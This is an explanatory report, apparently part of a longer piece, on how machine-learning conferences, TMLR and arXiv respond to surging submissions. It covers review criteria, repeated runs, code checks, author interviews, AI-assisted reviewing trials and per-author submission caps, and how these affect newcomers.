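- General papers, which NeurIPS expected to be the majority, face the usual questions.
- Theory papers need correct proofs, and reviewers shouldn't penalize them for having no experiments.
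- Use-Inspired papers must address a real need of people outside the NeurIPS community, and their authors should compare new methods with whatever those people commonly use.
- Concept & Feasibility papers present a highly novel idea that is too big to test fully in one paper.
- Negative Results papers explain a surprising failure or limit.

The half-point paper is a General one, so under NeurIPS's guidelines reviewers consider whether others are likely to use its ideas and whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier work. It does improve on earlier work, but only slightly. In NeurIPS's handbook, an "accept" requires high potential value in at least one subfield or moderate-to-high impact in several. The two borderline scores are for technically solid papers with drawbacks such as limited evaluation. No score clearly fits a thoroughly tested paper of low importance, so the result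 would depend on who reviewed it.

NeurIPS's Negative Results type gives Karl and colleagues part of what they wanted, since authors can report a failure without offering a fix. But the finding has to contradict a popular belief and matter to many people. That would exclude most reports of ordinary failures that could save another team two months. Neither of NeurIPS's two example papers is about a new method that failed. One proves that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other shows that standard theory doesn't explain why neural networks do well on new data.

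The types add little work for reviewers, but authors can't change their choice after submitting, even if they're new and picked the wrong one. There doesn't seem to be any evidence yet on whether reviewers apply the types consistently.

ACL, a language-processing conference, tried something simpler in 2023. Reviewers scored "soundness" and "excitement" separately, and soundness counted for more. The organizers wanted to know whether a paper with three middling scores was sound but dull or exciting but shaky. The half-point paper would score high on soundness and low on excitement, so the area chair could at least see what the disagreement was about. Early reports highlighted the excitement scores, which led some reviewers to think excitement mattered more than it did.

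### Tuned baselines, repeated runs and shared code

Re-tests show that many reported gains come from a badly tuned baseline or a lucky run. In 2023 ACL told its reviewers to check for both. Reviewers can rarely tell from a paper whether the baseline could have been tuned better, but they can check whether it was tuned with equal effort if the paper reports how many settings were tried for each method.

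Repeated runs are easier to check, but the number needed varies enormously. Let *σ* be the standard deviation between runs and *δ* the true gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, a team has to run each method about *n* times, where

*n* ≈ 16 × (*σ* / *δ*)²

For a half-point gain, this gives 6 runs if scores vary by 0.3 points, 64 if they vary by 1 point, and 1,600 if they vary by 5 points, as they can on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. A rule requiring ten seeds would therefore be enough for the imagined paper but far too weak for the same gain on AIME.

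The cost of a run varies even more. Running two methods ten times each costs $200 if a run costs $10, and $200,000 if it costs $10,000. Requiring a fixed number of runs would therefore exclude many university groups from research on larger models. A fairer rule would require authors to report the variation they observed and limit their claims accordingly. NeurIPS already reminds reviewers who ask for new experiments that authors may lack the computing power to run them quickly.

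Ablations further multiply the compute needed, because a method with five new parts needs at least five more versions. That may be good, since it gives authors a reason to leave out parts that do nothing.

Since 2019 NeurIPS has used a checklist to remind authors to report such details. Authors must complete it, but answering "no" to a question is typically not a reason for rejection. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the first year, did not determine how much the checklist improved papers or reviews.

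The best data come from language processing. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analyzed the checklists for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors seemed to report more about their settings, computing use and the spread of their results than they had before the checklist, although the improvement may then have stalled. Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but careful authors probably write better papers anyway, so this doesn't show that the checklist helped. Submissions with "yes" to every question were accepted less often than the trend would suggest, perhaps because some authors ticked every box without reading the questions.

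Authors also overstate what they share. Magnusson and colleagues cite a check of NeurIPS 2019 submissions in which 38.8% of authors said they had provided code, but the share was 27.7% when counting only code that at least one reviewer confirmed. In their own data, reviewers rated papers with code as easier to reproduce but accepted them at almost the same rate as papers without it, so authors had little to gain from sharing code before the decision.

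*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) examined papers accepted by five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share with public code fell at all five in 2025, and had been falling at ICLR since 2023. Papers with code received more than twice as many citations on average, but they may differ in other ways, such as having better-funded authors.

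Code also doesn't guarantee a correct result. It can differ from what the paper describes, or train on test data by mistake. Hicsonmez and colleagues therefore propose two checks that take less work. Authors would submit the logs their software records during training, and a script that recalculates the reported scores from the model's saved outputs. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short script took about 5 minutes and checking a long one took 45 to 60. If one reviewer checked a script for each of the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026, the checks would take between 2,600 and 31,000 hours, or 1% to 17% of the conference's estimated reviewing time.

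The half-point paper would pass all of these checks, but so could a paper with an untuned baseline, because its logs would be genuine. Someone could also forge the saved outputs. The checks would mainly catch honest mistakes and careless fabrication, like the placeholder results in some ICLR 2027 submissions. Nobody seems to have directly compared a conference that enforces such requirements with one that doesn't, so the case for them depends mostly on the re-tests.

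### Clearer writing

On August 28, 2026, TMLR announced that it would put more emphasis on clear writing. Its criteria now include whether a paper communicates its findings clearly to human readers. Reviewers can reject a paper with useful findings if nobody can work out what problem it addresses or how the authors ran the experiments. Other presentation problems count against a paper only if they make the work substantially harder to understand.

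Some evidence suggests that readable papers are easier to reproduce. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a study by Raff, who tried to re-implement 255 papers without looking at the original code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The best predictor of success was readability, meaning clear details and informative pseudocode (a program outlined in near-ordinary language).

Clear prose is no longer good evidence of effort, because AI can write it easily. Requiring clarity still helps readers, whoever wrote the paper, and if clear prose is easy to produce, honest authors can meet the requirement with little extra work. According to TMLR, papers written entirely by today's AI systems, with little human involvement, are unlikely to be clear and interesting enough. An AI system can write smooth paragraphs that leave out how the experiment worked, and a reviewer has to read closely to notice.

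### Ambition, and who can afford it

From January 2027, TMLR will also expect projects to be much more ambitious than they were a year or two ago. It suggests that authors who have done what used to be enough for a paper then ask how to make the results more useful. For example, someone with a new algorithm could build a tool for people to use directly, someone studying AI for science could run laboratory experiments, and a team with a new optimizer could test it in a large open training run.

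The paper with the half-point gain would probably be rejected. An AI agent with a few generic instructions might well find a gain of that size on a familiar benchmark, and TMLR will treat such work as a class project. The team could improve its chances by showing why the change helps or that it helps much larger models.

The main objection to this standard is that the second option is expensive. Some kinds of ambitious work don't need much computing power. A demonstration website may take an afternoon with AI tools, and registering a study's plan in advance is free. But a university group can't replace a large training run with a website, because results can change with scale. The optimizers that Wen and colleagues re-tested lost most of their advantage as models grew. TMLR could avoid much of the harm to groups with small budgets by letting them answer a harder question at a small scale.

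Ambition will also be hard to judge consistently. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees agreed much less about a paper's potential impact than about its overall quality. TMLR's standard is supposed to change with AI's abilities, which are changing quickly, so a project that seems ambitious when a student starts it could be only as ambitious as a class project by the time the student submits it.

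TMLR will also ask each author for a sentence or two on how the paper fits their broader research, to discourage people from producing one paper after another. It will publish the answers once the authors' names are public. A researcher can say that a paper is a first step in a new direction, and an undergraduate can say that it is a first project. A language model could write a plausible statement in seconds, so the requirement won't keep out anyone determined to mislead, but it may embarrass someone who has to explain ten unrelated papers in public.

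### Interviews before review

For some submissions, TMLR will require authors to take an automated interview before the paper goes to reviewers. In earlier informal interviews, most of the authors Shah met couldn't answer questions about their own papers. TMLR says it based the system's questions on research into educational testing and tried them out on people.

The half-point team would have no trouble explaining its work, but other honest authors might. Someone who understands a paper perfectly can still do badly in a spoken interview because of nerves, a speech disability, or having to use a second language. Written answers would be easier for these authors, but people could also more easily have an AI system write them.

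The share of failed authors who do understand their papers depends on whom the editors choose to interview. Suppose an interview fails 90% of authors who don't understand their papers and, by mistake, 5% of those who do. If TMLR interviewed 1,000 authors and 100 of them didn't understand their papers, it would fail 90 of those and 45 of the others, so a third of the failures would be mistakes. If 500 of the 1,000 didn't understand their papers, it would fail 450 of those and 25 of the others, so about one failure in 19 would be a mistake.

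Interviewing only authors who seem suspicious is therefore more accurate, but it concentrates the burden on them. Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026) warn in *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* that AI detectors make more mistakes about people who aren't native English speakers. If editors used detectors to choose whom to interview, these people would face more interviews and might also find them harder. Letting authors retake a failed interview, or speak to a person, would reduce the harm.

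### Names and videos at STOC

STOC's organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more, after about 800 in each of the previous two years. They will limit how many papers one person can submit, have authors submit under their own names, post every submission publicly, and require at least one author to explain the paper in a video. The program committee voted for these rules after long debates, and the organizers describe them as experiments.

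STOC's organizers hope that making submissions public will encourage authors to submit finished papers. Public submissions also let reviewers use AI systems without breaking confidentiality. The video doesn't have to be polished and STOC won't publish it, so making it takes an honest author perhaps a few hours. Reviewers can watch it if they suspect that the authors don't understand their own paper. A determined author could read out a script written by AI, so a video is weaker evidence of understanding than an interview with unexpected questions.

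The half-point team could easily meet these rules, but meeting them wouldn't make its paper any more important. STOC would probably reject the paper even if it covered experimental work, because it accepts only papers that its program committee considers among the best.

The most serious objection to showing reviewers the authors' names is that they may favor famous ones. TMLR's guidelines cited "ample evidence" that outcomes may be biased when reviewers know who the authors are. From January, however, TMLR will relax anonymity so that authors can submit public tools. STOC's organizers answer that people should stand behind their work, and that reviewers without conflicts of interest are easier to find when names are visible.

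Bias can be a problem in theoretical computer science too. STOC has to decide which correct proofs are important, and a famous name can easily influence that decision, even though it shouldn't change whether a proof is correct. A conference could hide the names until reviewers have submitted their first scores. That would conflict with posting the papers publicly, but it would keep most of the other benefits.

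### Letting AI check the evidence

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave one AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work, and it critiqued its own draft before finishing the review. It didn't give scores or replace any human reviewers.

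Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine questions. The biggest advantage, 0.67 points, was in finding technical errors. But AI reviews were rated worse at separating major problems from minor ones and as making more technical errors. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to answer, so supporters or opponents could have skewed the results. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

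Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 76% of the errors in correctness and 75% of those in the experiments, but only 45% of those in how a paper presented its significance. These figures don't count false alarms, which can be common. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of false-positive rates as high as 35% in error-detection tools.

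TMLR began a similar trial in July 2026. Every submission gets the usual human reviews and one AI review that assesses only soundness. The AAAI results support that restriction.

Letting AI decide which papers to accept would be much riskier. Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, but 0.49 with each other. Human reviewers disagree a lot too, but two human reviews of the same paper have a correlation of about 0.29 in Arbuzov and colleagues' model. Averaging several AI reviews won't help much if they make the same mistakes.

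AI reviewers were also easy to influence. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite each paper in response to an AI review, without any new experiments, for about $0.25 per paper. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as adding words like "robust" and "consistent", and some of the more substantial ones were interpretations that the results didn't support.

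These results come from a single reviewing prompt and from models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the best available. They also concern scores, which AAAI's system and checks for specific errors don't have to produce. A reviewer can verify a claim that an equation is wrong, but not a score of 7. Wei and colleagues, who want much more AI assistance in reviewing, agree that AI can't yet be trusted to decide alone.

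Better evidence should come from two experiments in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigned whether and how reviewers could use AI, and had area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which rules each reviewer had been given. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, showed AI reviews only to authors, after they had responded to the human reviews, and asked them how accurate the AI reviews were.

Neither an AI system nor a human reviewer can tell from reading the half-point paper whether the team actually tuned its baseline. An AI agent that reran the code and tried other settings often could. If this cost $282 per paper, the average for a model's run in Jaffe and Sherburn's study of research tasks, checking the 7,900 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2026 would cost about $2.2 million, compared with roughly $92 million for human reviewing at Sculley and colleagues' rate. The cost would be far higher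 for papers about large models, and the check would be impossible without code or data. But for small experiments, conferences may soon be able to test a claim instead of asking reviewers how convincing it looks.

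## Limits on submissions and their cost to newcomers and open research

AI agents that re-run experiments may eventually make papers easier to judge. For now, most venues are trying to hold down the number of papers by limiting how many each author can submit. The table shows the limits at ICLR, CVPR, STOC, TMLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review.

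| Venue | Most papers per author | If no author is a qualified reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 | one such paper per author |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 | one such paper per author |
| ACL conferences, from October 2026 | 20 per review cycle, 5 as first author | lottery, unless someone qualified agrees to review in return |
| STOC 2027 | 5 | no special rule |
| TMLR | 2 a year alone, 9 a year in teams of nine | no special rule, but reviewers and editors get double |

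Fees are less common than caps. TMLR charges nothing, and IJCAI's $100 fee applied only to an author's additional papers, so a newcomer with one paper paid nothing. A fee restricts rich labs less than a cap does, because they can pay it and keep submitting.

### Who counts as a qualified reviewer

ICLR considers authors qualified if they have had at least one paper accepted at any of 25 listed conferences and journals. Unqualified authors can still appear on up to 20 submissions if each has a qualified co-author, but on only one submission without a qualified co-author. After authors register their abstracts, ICLR warns those who are over either limit. If they are still over it when the papers are due, the organizers reject papers at random until everyone is within the limits.

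CVPR has the same one-paper rule but counts different venues. It includes computer graphics venues and excludes TMLR and the ACL conferences, so someone whose only publication is in TMLR is qualified at ICLR but a newcomer at CVPR. CVPR considers only the publications in an author's OpenReview profile. Authors import their papers from the DBLP bibliography, and those whose DBLP record is ambiguous must first resolve that with DBLP, which can take time.

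STOC's cap of five is the strictest of the conference caps. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just received 50% and 66% more submissions than a year earlier, and STOC's 99 committee members want to discuss the papers properly. With 1,600 submissions, there would be about 16 per member, twice as many as in 2026.

### TMLR's yearly budget

Most caps count each paper in full toward every author's limit. Shah (2026) objects in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* that this treats a solo paper like one with 20 authors, and that a supervisor who reaches the cap can block students who have submitted very little. But if each paper were divided equally among its authors' limits, people could submit more papers by adding names.

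Shah's formula is a compromise, and TMLR announced in June 2026 that it would introduce annual quotas. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2. With the settings TMLR chose, a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

*f*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + 1/2^*p* + 1/3^*p* + … + 1/*a*^*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how quickly the cost falls as the author list grows. If *p* is 0, the authors split the cost equally. TMLR wanted someone who always works in a team of nine to be able to submit nine papers a year, so the sum in the formula has to equal 9/2 = 4.5 for nine authors. That gives *p* ≈ 0.54.

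For a paper with five authors, the sum is 1 + 0.69 + 0.55 + 0.47 + 0.42 ≈ 3.1. The paper takes 1/3.1 ≈ 0.32 from each author's budget, so a budget of 2 is enough for six such papers.

| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

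Shah also worked out when padding the author list would benefit a lead author. In a survey-based model of credit, the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*) of the credit. If *p* is 1, padding can't raise a lead author's total credit above what solo papers would earn, but it can if *p* is lower. With TMLR's settings, someone who padded every paper to nine authors could submit nine papers and earn 0.35 units of credit for each, or 3.2 in total, compared with 2 for working alone. The padding would also use up the other eight people's budgets, and TMLR forbids listing anyone who didn't contribute.

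Desk rejections also count toward the quota. At TMLR's average desk-rejection rate of 53%, a solo author has about a 28% chance (0.53²) of using up the year's quota without getting a full review. The quota is less unfair to solo authors than it appears from the table, though, because nine people who put their names on all of each other's papers can submit only nine a year between them, or one per person.

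### A lottery for papers that bring no reviewer

Since April 2024, ACL Rolling Review has required at least one author of each submission to volunteer as a reviewer. According to its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, this helped but didn't provide enough reviewers. The shortage became acute in 2026, when submissions rose by 62% between the January and May cycles, from 10,518 to 17,087, while qualified reviewers increased by 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636. The organizers raised the reviewing duties of people who had already submitted. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), they apologized for the lack of warning.

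ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) limits the number of papers reviewed to what the available reviewers can handle. A paper is guaranteed a review only if its authors provide a qualified reviewer or chair. One person can secure this guarantee for at most two papers, which means writing up to ten reviews. All other papers enter a lottery for the remaining places, and the organizers desk-reject those not drawn.

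A newcomer's chance in the lottery depends on how many reviews others write beyond what their own papers need. In May, 38% of submissions came without a reviewer. Suppose that share stays the same and every paper needs three reviews. If the people who serve write three reviews for each paper they cover, no reviews are left for the lottery papers. Four would leave enough for about 54% of the lottery papers, and five, the maximum, would leave enough for all of them. The real chances are probably lower at any given load, because some of these people will serve as area chairs instead of reviewing.

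ICLR guarantees newcomers one submission. ACL Rolling Review considered doing the same but decided it couldn't, because most authors of the 38% had submitted only one paper, and exempting them would have left most of the extra work in place.

### ICLR's reasons, and the costs it expects

ICLR justified its one-paper rule partly by citing the 20% of its 2026 submissions that had no reciprocal reviewer among their authors. It desk-rejected a quarter of these. The overall acceptance rate implies that it accepted roughly 16% of the rest, compared with 31% of papers by committee members. Including the desk rejections, it accepted about 12% of the submissions without a reciprocal reviewer.

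These figures are rough. A quarter of 20% is 5% of all submissions, but the conference's retrospective lists desk rejections for all reasons at 4%, so the chairs must have rounded or started from a different total. They also identified the papers by comparing author lists with the program committee. The 20% therefore includes papers by experienced researchers who didn't review that year and wouldn't be subject to the new rule.

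The 20-paper cap affects very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026 and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers and say they could have defended a much lower number. They chose a high one because junior researchers can't always control how many papers their supervisor signs, and a strict cap at short notice could have made them lose their submissions. The cap is mainly meant to stop spam and large-scale evasion of the one-paper rule.

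The chairs expect the rules to hurt established researchers from other fields who have published only outside the listed venues, and junior researchers with several good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. They also acknowledge that qualified authors now have a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they had no part in, and they ask people to report such offers.

A group of newcomers could get around the limit by adding a qualified person as a gift author. That person can appear on 20 papers and has to review at least six in return, but those 20 papers need about 60 reviews, so the conference might gain only a tenth of the reviewing it needs for them. ACL Rolling Review handles this better. Its qualified person doesn't have to be an author, so someone can help a newcomer without claiming credit for the work, and the limit of two papers keeps the reviewing in balance.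 But this person has to know the paper and vouch that it is ready for a top conference, which is a lot to ask of a stranger.

### What the limits achieve in a simulation

Arbuzov and colleagues added authors to their model of noisy reviewing and used it to compare ICLR's one-paper rule with two stricter limits that no conference has adopted. One admits a paper only if at least one author has had a paper accepted before. The other allows each lead author to submit only the two papers they rate highest. They didn't simulate the 20-paper cap because so few authors reach it.

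| Limit | Papers kept out | Best 3% that get in | Accepted papers from the bottom half | Kept-out papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% | 10.4% | – |
| ICLR's one-paper rule | 3.6% | 89% | 10.7% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 9.8% | 84% | 11.3% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24.4% | 89% | 11.1% | 29% |

Reviewing time falls by about the same percentage as submissions, so ICLR's rule saves about 4% of reviewing time. The newest authors lead 76% of the papers the rule keeps out but make up 29% of all authors in the model.

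ICLR's data suggest a similar reduction in submissions. About 40% of its papers without a reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, came from people who had submitted more than one such paper. If each of these people had submitted two and dropped one, total submissions would fall by 4%.

In the simulation, the rule also doesn't improve selection, but this result is less certain. New authors in the model are as able as everyone else, and authors with a past acceptance are only slightly better than those without one, so the papers the rule keeps out are about as good as the rest. At the real ICLR, papers without a qualified reviewer did much worse. The rule probably keeps out weaker papers in practice than in the model, although a 4% reduction can't change the program much either way. At the size of ICLR 2026, the rule would have kept out about 700 papers. If they were typical of papers without a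 qualified reviewer, the conference would otherwise have accepted about 80 of them.

The limit of two papers looks better than Arbuzov and colleagues suggest. Under it, 89% of the best papers get in, the same share as under ICLR's rule, and the conference saves 24% of its reviewing time instead of 4%. The limit drops about 6% of the best papers before anyone reads them, which Arbuzov and colleagues stress, but it also removes a lot of competition, so the best papers that remain have a better chance. It burdens prolific authors, not newcomers, and they could submit the dropped papers to the next conference.

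This result depends on authors judging their own papers more accurately than a single reviewer does. The ICML ranking experiment gives some support for that, but the participating authors knew their rankings wouldn't affect decisions. The limit also applies only to lead authors, so a professor could still supervise ten students who submit two papers each. ACL's much looser cap of five papers also applies only to first authors.

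### Papers rejected only because of a cap

When authors exceed a cap, the organizers have to choose which papers to drop. Suppose the cap is 20 and two professors have 21 papers each, including one they wrote together. The organizers can bring both professors down to 20 by dropping the joint paper. If they instead drop a different paper from each, they reject one more paper than necessary.

*Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes an algorithm that satisfies the cap while keeping as many papers as possible, and tests it on 11 years of ICLR submissions. The figure in its full title, up to 19% fewer unnecessary desk rejections, comes from applying a cap of 22 to the ICLR 2024 data, where the algorithm reduced rejections from 26 to 21.

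Five papers make no difference to a conference with thousands of submissions, but one of them could be a student's only paper. ICLR's random method also puts such students at risk. If a professor with 25 papers ignores the warning, the organizers will reject five at random, so a student who co-wrote just one of the 25 has a 20% chance of losing it. The student can't prevent this unless the professor agrees to withdraw some papers.

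### arXiv's new restrictions

Researchers who can't submit a paper to a conference can usually still post it as a preprint, but arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year. On October 31, 2025, its computer science section stopped taking review articles (surveys of earlier work) and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. According to The Decoder, volunteer moderators were facing a surge of review articles that were probably AI-generated and offered little insight. The rule doesn't cover every computer science paper still under review, and 404 Media had to correct a story that made it appear to.

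Until January 2026, a university email address was enough to post on arXiv for the first time. Jones (2026) reports that first-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field.

In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly hadn't checked what an AI wrote for them, for example because they had left in invented references or the chatbot's remarks. After the ban, they can post only papers that have passed peer review elsewhere, according to the announcement, which 404 Media quotes. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

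On October 1, 2026, arXiv introduced the broadest restriction, limiting everyone to two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, and September's record number led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to need a limit, and moderators dealt with those people individually.

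According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit counts papers that arXiv turns down but not papers that a co-author submits. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting. A team of five could then post ten papers a month, while someone working alone could post two. Even two a month is far more than most people need, since the average arXiv computer scientist appears on fewer than three papers a year.

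The limit has had no obvious effect so far. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions might have risen faster without the limit, but one month is too short to tell.

### Who loses

Suppose two first-year students have each finished three equally good papers. One has a supervisor who has published at NeurIPS and is a co-author on all three, so the first student can submit all three to ICLR. The other works alone, or in a department where nobody has published in machine learning, and can submit only one. The first student can get an arXiv endorsement from the supervisor, while the second may have to email strangers to ask for one. At an ACL conference, the supervisor could guarantee reviews for two of the first student's papers, but the second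 student would have to enter all three in the lottery.

Researchers from other disciplines face the same limits, however experienced they are. A biologist or statistician with decades of journal articles counts as a newcomer at ICLR. So does someone who has published only at STOC or at COLT, a leading conference on the theory of machine learning, because neither is on ICLR's list. These researchers can ask the organizers to add a venue, or they can find a qualified co-author. A co-author might improve the paper by contributing to it, but adding someone in name only would just get it past the limit.

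For AI safety research, arXiv's rule on position papers probably matters more than its monthly limit. A safety team can still post an experiment showing dangerous behavior in a new model as soon as it is ready. But a survey of such experiments, or a paper arguing that companies should change how they test models, may have to wait for peer review, which takes about three months at ICLR and longer if the first venue rejects the paper. By then companies may have replaced the models it discusses.

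arXiv still accepts replications as ordinary research papers, so the caps at conferences and journals are the greater risk to them. A researcher who can submit only a few papers will probably choose those most likely to help with a job, and a re-test of someone else's method is rarely one of them. Someone who re-tests published claims alone can send TMLR two reports a year, although TMLR explicitly welcomes such studies. Combining several re-tests in one paper would help, and may also produce a better paper. There don't seem to be any figures yet on how many safety papers or replications the new rules have delayed or prevented.

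Rich universities can reduce the effect on their own researchers. The Stanford Digital Repository now invites Stanford authors to post the surveys and position papers that arXiv won't take, and gives each one a permanent identifier. People elsewhere can post their work publicly on free general repositories such as Zenodo, but fewer machine-learning researchers would come across it there than on arXiv.

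### What an overwhelmed system does to newcomers

The organizers reply that newcomers would also suffer without limits. The ICLR chairs say they don't want to keep people out for lack of academic qualifications, and that the status quo would burden the vast majority of authors more than limits would. Newcomers have more to lose from bad reviews than established researchers, who can ask colleagues for comments and will find readers even if a conference rejects them. Some of the junior researchers affected by ICLR's rule have several papers to submit at once only because overworked reviewers misjudged those papers before.

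Without a limit on submissions, the organizers of ACL's May cycle lowered the qualifications for reviewing and gave authors with several papers more reviews to write so that every paper could be reviewed. They knew this might make the reviews worse. ACL Rolling Review concluded that there were too many "good-faith, properly formatted research papers" for the system to handle, so junk submissions were not the main problem.

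This is a good argument for limits that noticeably reduce the work, but ICLR's rule probably doesn't. If it kept out 3.6% of papers in 2027, as in the simulation, that was about 1,500 papers, while the number reviewed grew by more than 21,000. The rule may have kept out many more, because the chairs expected far more papers without a qualified reviewer than in 2026. But a rule that guarantees every newcomer one paper can't reduce the work much if most newcomers only have one. ACL's lottery does match the number of papers to the number of reviewers, but it leaves some newcomers with no review at all.

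ACL is also trying to turn more newcomers into reviewers. It has widened the list of publications that qualify someone to review, and it will consider people with excellent reviewing records who lack those publications. It plans to match newcomers with mentors and to let experienced assistant reviewers become full reviewers. If these plans work, people who have never published at a major conference could earn a guaranteed review of their own work by reviewing well.
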